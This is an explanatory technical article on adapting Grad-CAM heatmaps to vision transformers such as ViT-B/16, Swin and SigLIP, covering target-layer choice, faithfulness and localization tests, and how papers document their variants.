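# Grad-CAM and its alternatives for vision transformers and vision-language models

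## Grad-CAM, vision transformers and how heatmaps are tested

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for showing which regions of an image influenced a neural network's output. It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of scores that is enlarged to the size of the image and usually laid over it in colour. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional neural networks, then the dominant type of image model (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). Many newer image models are vision transformers, which process an image as a list of small patches. Vision transformers also process the images in many systems that combine pictures with text, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. Researchers apply Grad-CAM to these models too, but it has to be adapted, and there are several alternatives.

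A heatmap can reveal a fault that an accuracy figure does not show. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy was 90% on a more balanced test set.

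### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Early layers have fine grids and respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger things such as parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they reasoned that it best balances meaningful features with precise positions. In VGG, a standard network at the time, each feature map in that layer has 14 × 14 cells.

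The procedure starts from a target score, the single number to explain. For a classifier this is $y^c$, the score of class $c$ before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities). Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train the network, gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map: the rate at which the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of feature map $A^k$ and so obtains one weight per map:

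$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Bilinear interpolation, a smooth form of enlargement, stretches the resulting 14 × 14 grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and another to floppy ears, in a picture of a cat beside a dog. For the class "tiger cat", the stripes map gets a positive weight and the ears map a negative one, so the weighted sum is positive over the cat and negative over the dog. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the cat is highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues use this step because negative cells probably belong to other classes. They found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted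 more than the target class and localized it less well. If the target is "boxer" instead, the feature maps stay the same but the weights change, and the heatmap highlights the dog. A method is class-specific if its heatmap changes in this way with the class or text being explained.

The weights contain no spatial information because the averaging removes it. The heatmap's spatial information comes entirely from the feature maps, so the method depends on each cell of a feature map still representing its own part of the image. The target score can be any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, including the log-probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question about the image.

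Grad-CAM has its firmest justification in one particular kind of network, the kind for which its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), was made. There the last feature maps go through global average pooling, which replaces each map by its mean, and a single linear layer with weights $w_k^c$ turns those means into class scores. Swapping the order of the sums gives

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

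The inner sum on the right is the CAM heatmap. Its cells add up to the class score, apart from the constant $1/Z$, so each cell's value is its contribution to the score. The gradient of $S^c$ with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the same weights up to a constant factor. In other networks, the weight is only a local, linear approximation of the computation between the feature maps and the score. VGG, for example, has several fully connected layers there, though every region of its last feature maps still feeds into them.

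### An image inside a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Experiments on heatmaps usually use ViT-B/16, their smallest model with 16-pixel patches.

For example, the model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map converts them into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The model adds a position embedding to each patch token, which is a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts one extra vector at the front of the list, the class token (written [CLS] in papers), which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. From here on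 the model works with 197 tokens.

The list passes through 12 layers, each of which consists of an attention step and a small neural network. Attention moves information between tokens. From every token, learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a number for how well the two match, and a softmax turns each token's matches into weights that add up to one. With the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

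$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The matrix $A$ is the attention map, here a table of 197 × 197 weights. Its row $i$ shows how much token $i$ draws on every token in the list, and row $i$ of the output $O$ is the corresponding weighted average of the values. ViT-B/16 does this 12 times side by side in each layer, in separate heads with their own matrices and with $d = 64$, and then joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to 768 numbers per token. One image thus gives rise to 144 attention maps.

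The attention output does not replace the tokens. A skip connection adds it to what was there before, so that every token keeps its earlier content. The small neural network that follows, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and moves nothing between them; it too has a skip connection. If $z_{\ell-1}$ is the list of tokens that enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

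Here MSA stands for the multi-head attention just described and LN for layer normalization, which brings each token's numbers to a common scale.

After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the class token and passes it through a linear layer to produce the class scores. It does not use the 196 final patch tokens, so the image affects the prediction only through information that attention carried into the class token, in the twelfth layer or an earlier one.

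### Where Grad-CAM's assumptions fail

The easiest difficulty to fix is that a convolutional feature map has height and width, but a list of tokens does not. The patches are listed row by row, so one can drop the class token and reshape the remaining 196 vectors into a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels, one for each number in the vector. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, caution that this reshaping is for visualization and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally. They also point out that Grad-CAM assumes each channel encodes a meaningful visual pattern, which the design of tokens does not guarantee.

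The model learns the grid layout of the patches during training. Its position embeddings initially contain no information about rows and columns, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings and the rows and columns were visible in the pattern. They also trained a version without position information, which receives the patches as an unordered bag. With a linear classifier fitted to five labelled images per class, this version still reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 64.2% for the normal version.

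ViT-B/16 has no global average pooling before its classifier. The class score depends only on the final class token, so its gradient with respect to every final patch token is exactly zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed this out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, where they needed a version of Grad-CAM for comparison. Applying Grad-CAM as in a convolutional network, with the last layer's patch tokens as feature maps and their averaged gradients as weights, therefore produces a blank heatmap. The features have to come from an earlier point in the network, but the original method doesn't specify which one.

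The problem comes from the class token, not from transformers in general. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the final patch tokens and classifying from the mean. This performed very poorly at first because the learning rate was unsuitable, but with a different one the two designs worked about equally well. When a model averages the tokens this way, every final patch token receives a gradient. Wall and colleagues note that many models derived from the vision transformer do not use a class token.

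Reshaping a vision transformer's tokens into a grid does not restore the locality that Grad-CAM assumes. In a convolutional network, each cell draws on a neighbourhood that widens gradually from layer to layer, whereas in a vision transformer every token can draw on every other token in every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head moved information across the image. Some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image while others attended mainly to nearby patches, and in the upper half of the network most heads attended widely. A patch token from a late layer may therefore hold information from the opposite corner of the image, so heat on its square does not prove that the evidence came from there. Skip connections counteract this mixing by preserving what each token held before. How much of a token's original content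 survives to a given layer has to be measured, and Grad-CAM's formula does not account for it.

### Testing a heatmap

A heatmap can look sharp and plausible but still misrepresent the model, so researchers have devised two kinds of numerical test. Localization tests measure whether the heatmap highlights the object that people have marked, and faithfulness tests measure whether it reflects what the model's output depends on. The results can differ because a model may rely on the background. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that a network could use grass to detect cows. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the grass would then fail a localization test.

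Most tests of faithfulness remove parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, measured the change in the network's score, and compared those changes with the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM's correlation is higher but still modest, and it comes from convolutional networks, for which the method was designed.

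The usual tests for transformers are positive and negative perturbation, as Chefer and colleagues ran them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Positive perturbation masks each image's pixels from the highest heatmap score to the lowest and tracks the model's mean accuracy as the masked share grows from 10% to 90%. If the heatmap ranks the most important pixels highest, accuracy drops sharply early on, so a low area under the curve is good. Negative perturbation masks the lowest-scored pixels first, so accuracy should stay high for as long as possible, and a high area is good. The heatmaps can be drawn for either the predicted class or the true class. This choice affects only class-specific methods, which should do better with the true class.

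Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion, which track the probability of one class rather than accuracy over many images. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first, and a lower area under the probability curve indicates a better heatmap. Insertion starts with a degraded image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a higher area is better. The results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value instead of blurring, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a blank canvas the outline of the restored region can influence the prediction. For example, a classifier may take an oval piece of any picture for a balloon.

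Tests of localization need human annotations. Chefer and colleagues used 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories in which annotators had outlined the object. They counted every pixel above the heatmap's own mean as "object" and compared this region $H$ with the true mask $M$. Intersection over union is the area that the two share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

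If the heatmap marks 30% of the image, the object fills 20%, and they overlap on 15%, the union is 35% and the IoU is 0.43. The average of such values is the mean IoU, or mIoU. Papers often also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the thresholded heatmap classifies correctly, and mean average precision, which uses the raw scores without a threshold.

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), is a less demanding test. It uses only the highest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if that point lies on an annotated example of the object. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over categories. A heatmap can score a hit without covering the whole object, and when objects are large and central, even a poor heatmap can score well. Always pointing at the middle of the picture scored 69.5% on one of the paper's two test sets and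 27.7% on the other, where objects were smaller and scenes more crowded.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced the single point with the whole heatmap. Their energy-based pointing game measures the share of all heat that falls inside the object's bounding box:

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L^c_{ij}}$$

They tested only images in which the object filled no more than half the frame, because a heatmap spread evenly over the picture scores the fraction of the picture that the box covers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the object's exact outline instead of a box. The outline encloses 18% of the picture on average, so the expected score for an uninformative heatmap is 0.18.

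## Turning patch tokens into a Grad-CAM heatmap

Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer means treating the patch tokens at some layer as a stack of feature maps. In ViT-B/16, a layer's output is a table $F$ with row 0 for the class token, rows 1 to 196 for the patches, and 768 columns that serve as the channels.

### The recipe, step by step

The software first runs the image through the model and records $F$ at the chosen layer. Backpropagation from the target score $y^c$ then gives a second table of the same size, which holds the gradient of the score with respect to every entry of $F$. The class token has no place in the image, so row 0 drops out of both tables. Averaging the gradients over the 196 patches gives one weight per channel, and each patch's score is the weighted sum of its channels, with negative sums set to zero:

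$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k^c F_{ik}\Big)$$

The next step restores the image's layout. The first 14 scores form the top row of the grid, the next 14 form the second row, and so on, so patch 30 goes to the third row and second column. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

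Suppose there are four patches and two channels, and the mean gradients are 0.5 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second.

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top left) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (top right) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 (bottom left) | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 4 (bottom right) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heatmap before enlargement is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

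Patch 3 has the largest single activation in the table, but that activation is in a channel with a negative weight for the class, so the patch's heatmap value is zero.

Before laying the heatmap over the image, programs usually rescale it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, as Wall and colleagues describe. This changes nothing in the example, but it means the colours only show how patches rank within one image. If all four scores were a thousand times smaller, the picture would look the same.

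The pytorch-grad-cam library, an open-source collection of such methods, automates most of these steps. In its tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, the user supplies a target score, a target layer and a reshape function that matches the model. One vision transformer in the tutorial cuts a 384 × 384 pixel image into 32-pixel patches, giving 145 tokens. Removing the class token leaves 144, which form a 12 × 12 grid. Choosing the target layer is harder because the obvious choice fails.

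### Why the last block's output gives a blank heatmap

The counterpart of the last convolutional layer in ViT-B/16 would be the output of the twelfth block, as one attention step with its MLP is often called. Following the class token, row 0, through that block and into the classifier shows why the patch tokens have no gradient there:

$$z'_{12,0} = z_{11,0} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{11}))_0$$

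$$z_{12,0} = z'_{12,0} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{12,0}))$$

$$y^c = w_c\cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_{12,0}) + b_c$$

Patch tokens enter only in the first line, inside the attention step. After that step, the MLP, the normalizations and the classifier all work on the class token alone. The final patch tokens $z_{12,i}$, with $i \geq 1$, appear nowhere in the three lines, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_{12,i}} = 0 \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,196$$

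The same is true of the patch tokens at any other point after the last attention step, including the input and output of the last MLP. This follows from the model's architecture, so changing the image, class or trained weights does not help. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) add in *GradToken* that the final patch tokens get no training signal for the same reason.

A gradient can also be missing because of the layer's output type. According to pytorch-grad-cam, some layers in the HuggingFace model collection return a wrapper object instead of a plain array of numbers, and the library gets no gradients from those layers.

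### Why the step before it works

The normalized patch tokens that enter the last attention step still affect the score, because the class token draws on them there. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the documentation for the image-model toolbox MMPretrain, therefore warns against using the last block's output. Its example for ViT uses the first normalization layer of the twelfth block, which is named `layers.11.ln1` because the count starts at zero. Nishankar and colleagues used the same layer for ViT-B/16 in their benchmark and call it the standard pytorch-grad-cam recipe.

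The gradient takes two routes from the class token back to a patch. Let $n_j$ be the normalized token of patch $j$. In one attention head, it yields a value $v_j = W_V n_j$ and a key $k_j = W_K n_j$. The class token's query $q_0$ is compared with all keys to give the weights $a_{0j}$, and the head's output for the class token is $o_0 = \sum_j a_{0j}v_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $o_0$, the chain rule gives

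$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial n_j} = a_{0j}\left[W_V^{\top}g + \frac{g\cdot(v_j-o_0)}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^{\top}q_0\right]$$

The first term comes from the value, because changing $n_j$ changes what the class token receives from patch $j$. The second comes from the key, because changing $n_j$ also changes the attention weight the class token gives that patch. Increasing this weight raises the class score if the patch's value supports the class more than the current average $o_0$ does. The contributions from all 12 heads are added together.

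Grad-CAM then averages these gradients over the patches, and this has a consequence that the recipe does not make obvious. The weights $a_{0j}$ add up to one, and the differences $v_j - o_0$, weighted by $a_{0j}$, add up to zero. The average for one head is therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{196}\left[(1-a_{00})\,W_V^{\top}g - a_{00}\,\frac{g\cdot(v_0-o_0)}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^{\top}q_0\right]$$

where $a_{00}$ is the weight that the class token puts on itself. If that weight is small, the route through the keys nearly cancels, and patch $j$ gets a score of roughly $g\cdot v_j/196$ per head, apart from a constant shift due to bias terms. This measures whether the patch's content would favour the class if the class token drew on it. How much the class token actually drew on it has dropped out. Two patches can thus receive equal heat although one of them had a hundred times the attention of the other.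 This may contribute to a fault that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, in which Grad-CAM on a vision transformer highlights background that has nothing to do with the decision.

pytorch-grad-cam's HuggingFace tutorial goes back slightly further, to the output of the second-to-last block. These are the same tokens before normalization, and their gradient is non-zero for the same reason. The two heatmaps need not agree, however. Without normalization, a patch token with very large numbers can dominate the weighted sum. Still other tensors and weightings are possible, and the next section compares them.

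### Other classifier heads and extra tokens

The latest usable layer depends on how the model computes its output from its tokens. The grids below are for a 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Model | What the output is computed from | Tokens to drop | Latest usable layer | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class token | 1 | input normalization of last block | 14 × 14 |
| ViT-B/16 with averaging | mean of patch tokens | 0 | final patch tokens | 14 × 14 |
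| SigLIP with 16-pixel patches | attention-weighted mean of patch tokens | 0 | final patch tokens | 14 × 14 |
| DeiT with 16-pixel patches | class and distillation tokens | 2 | input normalization of last block | 14 × 14 |
| ViT-B/16 with four registers | class token | 5 | input normalization of last block | 14 × 14 |
| Swin | mean of the final grid | 0 | final normalization | 7 × 7 |

The simplest case is a model that averages its patch tokens. If it normalizes the tokens before averaging them and then applies a linear classifier, it has the form that class activation mapping was designed for, and the patch scores before the ReLU are exact contributions to the class score. If it normalizes after averaging, the weights are only a local approximation.

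SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, has no class token and pools its patch tokens by attention. It compares a learned query, which is the same for every image, with the keys of the final patch tokens and uses the resulting weights to average their values. This resembles the last attention step of ViT-B/16, but it comes after the last block, so the final patch tokens receive gradients through their keys and values. Because all the attention weight goes to patch tokens, the gradients through the keys cancel exactly when averaged over the patches, provided the target layer is the direct input to the pooling step. The output of the pooling step can't be used for a heatmap. Wall and colleagues point out that when attention queries come from outside the image, everything after that attention step has one row per query, not one per patch, and so can't form an image grid.

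DeiT is a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network's predictions, using a distillation token alongside the class token. Each token has its own classifier, and the model combines the two at test time. Neither classifier uses the final patch tokens, so the gradients for those tokens are zero at the last block's output, and Grad-CAM fails there too. At the last block's input, the gradient of the combined score reflects how both tokens use each patch. The gradient of the class token's score alone omits the distillation classifier's half of the prediction.

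Some models also have registers, which are extra tokens meant to keep global information out of the patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) add them after the patch embedding, give them learned starting values and discard them at the model's output. They used four in all their main experiments. Registers take part in attention throughout the network, so the class token can draw on them in the last block. The heatmap cannot show any part of the score that comes by that path, because registers don't correspond to squares in the image.

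The reshape function needs the number of extra tokens and their positions in the list. MMPretrain has a setting for the number. Forgetting the distillation token usually causes a visible error, because the remaining 197 rows do not fit a 14 × 14 grid. Removing the right number of rows from the wrong end of the list is worse, because the program still runs but puts the heat on the wrong squares.

### Swin and other hierarchical models

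Swin is a vision transformer whose token grid shrinks from stage to stage, much like the feature maps of a convolutional network. It starts with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which make a 56 × 56 grid, and merges neighbouring tokens three times, giving grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. Attention works within small windows, whose borders shift from one layer to the next. Swin has no class token. It normalizes the 49 final tokens, averages them and applies a linear classifier.

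Both MMPretrain and pytorch-grad-cam therefore use Swin's final normalization as the target layer, although the same choice would give a blank heatmap for ViT-B/16. The patch scores before the ReLU are again exact contributions to the class score. However, the heatmap is coarser than ViT-B/16's. Each of its 49 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, compared with 0.5% for a cell of ViT-B/16, and smooth enlargement can make the heatmap look more precise than it is. Nishankar and colleagues point out that windows restrict the flow of gradients between tokens, which can leave artefacts along the window borders in gradient-based heatmaps.

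The other hierarchical and hybrid models in their benchmark also lack a class token and end in a spatial map. Even so, Grad-CAM localizes badly on the benchmark's models with linear attention, which needs less computation than softmax attention. Some models with a shrinking grid do have a class token. For one of these, CvT, which combines convolutions with attention, pytorch-grad-cam's recipe removes the first token and uses the second-to-last layer of the last stage, as it does for an ordinary vision transformer. The safest way to choose a layer is to trace in the model's code which tokens the classifier uses.

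### Whether a deep token still stands for its patch

Reshaping places each score on the image patch its token came from, which is correct only if the token still mainly represents that patch after many layers of attention.

In most of the network, the content of each patch does seem to stay in place. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) mapped where in an image single features inside the MLPs of ViT-B/16 were active. One feature in layer 5 appeared to detect gravel. In a picture of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active on almost all the stony patches and not on the lizard. Other features, including some in deep layers, also traced regions of the image. In the last layer, however, a feature for shopping carts was active fairly evenly over the whole picture.

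To test this difference, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier trained on the class token, unchanged, to single patch tokens from the last layer. It classified 75.75% of the ImageNet validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal model, which would be very unlikely if each token held only one square of the image. They then kept the class token out of the first eleven layers and let it interact with the patches only in the twelfth. Accuracy was still 78.61%, so the class token can gather most of what it needs in the last attention step. Both results support the library recipe, because the input to the last attention step is the last point where the patch tokens have a gradient and comes before the layer that mixes them most.

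*From Edges to Depth* (2026) found a similar break by fitting linear probes, simple models that predict a property from a layer's tokens, to ViT-B/16. Object boundaries were easiest to predict from layers 5 and 6 and depth from layer 8, and both predictions collapsed at layer 12. The tokens that enter the last block are thus a compromise, because they are closer to the decision than those of the middle layers but probably carry less precise information about location.

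Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the last block. They compared its tokens with image patches using a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Each token was most similar to its own patch, though tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other edge patches. In a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, the cells of the final feature map were much less tied to their own locations, so the assumption behind Grad-CAM is not perfectly met there either.

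This result is partly compatible with that of Ghiasi and colleagues, although they regard the two as contradictory. A token can resemble its own patch more than any other patch and still contain a lot of information that all tokens share. The shared part matters for a heatmap because the classifier may respond to it. The two studies also used different models. Raghu and colleagues mostly used models trained on JFT-300M, a much larger collection than ImageNet, and found that the type of classifier head affected how well tokens preserved location information.

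Their measurements also suggest why tokens stay local through so many layers. At each layer, they compared the size of what the skip connection passed on with what the layer added. In the second half of the network, the skip connection dominated for patch tokens, while the class token took in mostly new content. Right after an attention step, without the skip connection, a token depended far less on its own patch.

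*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) altered some of a network's internal tokens and then reconstructed images from them. For a vision transformer, noise appeared in the altered tokens' own patches, and the rest of the image was unaffected. For DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on convolutional features, the altered tokens matched the affected image regions less closely. The vision transformer result shows that the information needed to reconstruct a patch stays mainly in that patch's token. The token may also contain other information, and Grad-CAM responds to whatever affects the class score, whether or not it helps reconstruct the patch.

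Some of the evidence against the assumption is weaker than it appears. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict each token's row and column in the image encoders of multimodal assistants. The classifiers succeeded in the early layers, but the information had largely vanished by the final ones. A heatmap does not need this information, because the reshape step takes each token's position from its order in the list. A token could lose its coordinates and still describe the image content in its own patch.

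The outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues studied are a clearer exception. In DINOv2, a large model, about 2% of the patch tokens had much larger norms than the rest, mostly in areas of uniform background. A linear probe identified the positions of 22.8% of these outliers, compared with 41.7% of normal tokens, and another probe reconstructed their pixels less accurately. Yet a classifier given one outlier token recognized aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one normal token. Heat on an outlier token therefore reflects information about the whole image, even though the heatmap shows it on a patch of sky or wall.

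Registers remove the outliers but not all of the displaced information. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each final patch token by its similarity to the class token and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a ResNet, whose averaged features took the place of the class token. Covering more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scored, did not reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and sometimes raised it slightly, whereas covering the lowest-scored patches reduced it sharply. The background tokens therefore resembled the class token even though the model's accuracy hardly depended on the background pixels, which suggests that information about the object had moved into those tokens.

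These are not Grad-CAM scores, and they come from the final tokens, after the mixing in the last layer, so they overstate the problem for a heatmap taken one step earlier. But the last attention step is probably not the only cause. When Shi and colleagues trained a smaller model with attention restricted to small windows in four of its layers, the share of hits rose from 50.1% to 52.1%. With windows in every layer, it reached 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The long-range attention that helps the model classify therefore also seems to carry information away from its source.

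## What "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can mean

The library recipe takes the normalized input of the last block and averages the gradients over the patches. It is only one of the procedures researchers call Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. Wall and colleagues catalogued the alternatives for a standard model and checked how authors document their choice.

### Where the heatmap can come from

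A transformer block computes several tables with one row per token. Wall and colleagues list six that could be used in place of a convolutional network's feature maps. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16.

| Place in the block | Size | What heat on a patch would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized input | 197 × 768 | the patch token's content before this block's attention step |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | how much the class token draws on the patch, in heads that favour the class |
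| Head outputs | 197 × 64 per head | what the patch token has just gathered from all tokens |
| Second normalization | 197 × 768 | the patch token's earlier content plus what it has gathered |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | what the MLP adds to the patch token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | everything the patch token holds at the end of the block |

When Grad-CAM uses attention weights, the heatmap usually comes from the class token's row of the attention matrix, which has one entry per patch, and the 12 heads take the place of the 768 channels.

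Wall and colleagues expect the later places in the block to give spatially weaker heatmaps, because each row then contains information from other patches. But the normalized input can also contain such information, since tokens entering the twelfth block have already been through eleven others. Wall and colleagues describe this input as free of information from other patches, which is true only in the sense that the block's own attention step has not yet mixed them.

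The channel weights can come from the patch tokens, as in the library recipe, or from the class token. With $F$ as the chosen table and row 0 as the class token, the second option is

$$\hat\alpha_k^c = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

The patch average measures how the class score would respond if channel $k$ rose slightly in every patch, while the class-token gradient measures the response to a rise in the class token alone. Applying the class-token gradient to the patches as weights assumes that a channel means the same thing in both kinds of token. At the output of the last block, this amounts to running a linearized classifier on each patch token. The heatmap is no longer blank, but it shows which patch tokens resemble the class rather than which ones influenced the score, since no patch token affects the score at that point.

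Each head has its own attention weights and output, so the program can add the heads either before or after removing negative values. Suppose a patch gets +3 from one head and −3 from another. Adding first gives the patch a score of 0, and removing negatives first gives it 3. Adding first therefore shows the net effect of all heads, while removing negatives first highlights every patch that gets a positive score for the class from at least one head.

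### What tokens and attention weights each leave out

The two most common starting points are normalized tokens and attention weights, and the heatmap from each leaves out information that the other shows. In one head of the last block, patch $j$ contributes roughly $a_{0j}(g\cdot v_j)$ to the class score, where $a_{0j}$ is the patch's attention weight, $v_j$ is its value, and $g$ is the gradient at the head's output. The product $g\cdot v_j$ measures how much the value supports the class.

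The token heatmap, as the previous section showed, keeps the patch's content and loses its attention weight. For the attention heatmap, the gradient of the score with respect to $a_{0j}$ is $g\cdot v_j$. Averaging this over the patches gives one weight for the whole head, $g\cdot\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the mean value. With $\bar a$ as the mean attention weight, and leaving aside the small terms from the keys and biases, the heat on patch $j$ is

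$$\text{tokens: } \bar a\,(g\cdot v_j) \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } a_{0j}\,(g\cdot \bar v)$$

Each version averages out one of the two factors. Suppose there are only two patches, and the class token draws nothing from itself.

| | Attention weight | $g\cdot v_j$ | Contribution | Token heatmap | Attention heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

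The patches contribute almost equally, but the token heatmap makes patch 2 three times as hot as patch 1, and the attention heatmap makes patch 1 four times as hot as patch 2. Both calculations follow Grad-CAM's formula.

The attention version's heatmap also can't vary much between classes. Choosing another class changes only 12 head weights, so if the heads attend to similar places, the heatmap hardly changes.

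### One photograph, more than a hundred heatmaps

Wall and colleagues drew the alternative heatmaps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Using six places in each of 12 layers, with two weightings, gives 144 heatmaps, and the plain attention of the class token in each layer adds 12. Trying both orders of combining heads would add 48 more.

Some of the heatmaps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the last layer. At the last layer, heatmaps weighted by the patch average could be nearly blank because the final patch tokens have no gradient. The inverted heatmaps may be related to Shi and colleagues' finding that background tokens can resemble the final class token more than the object's own tokens do. Weights taken from the class token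 would then highlight the background.

One image cannot show how often such contradictions occur or which version is best, and Wall and colleagues do not present it as a benchmark. The count also overstates how much choice researchers have in practice, since few people would publish a blank heatmap or one from the first layer. But a reader who knows only that a heatmap is "Grad-CAM" cannot tell whether it was the only one the researchers looked at or the most convincing of many.

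### What authors report

To see how much authors disclose, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open-access collection of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. That left about 550 candidates, which they read to find the ones that actually applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer. The final set of 175 also includes some earlier papers from elsewhere whose adaptations the others relied on.

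| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a cited adaptation that the authors say they used | 26 | 15% |
| A cited adaptation, without a clear statement that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

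The 26 papers in the second row contain 13 distinct adaptations, and the other 13 papers each follow one of these. Of those other 13, eight follow ALBEF, which applied Grad-CAM to the attention maps of an image-text model, and three follow Chefer and colleagues.

Even the 13 adaptations have little in common. Six start from token features and seven from attention maps. At least five multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, which skips the averaging step that defines Grad-CAM. It is unclear exactly where in the network five of them are applied. A 2025 lung-nodule classifier by Xue and colleagues averages the gradients within each token, which gives one weight per token instead of one per channel. The published formula then adds up the weighted tokens, which, taken literally, leaves a single vector with no positions. Wall and colleagues note that the step from this vector to a heatmap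 is missing.

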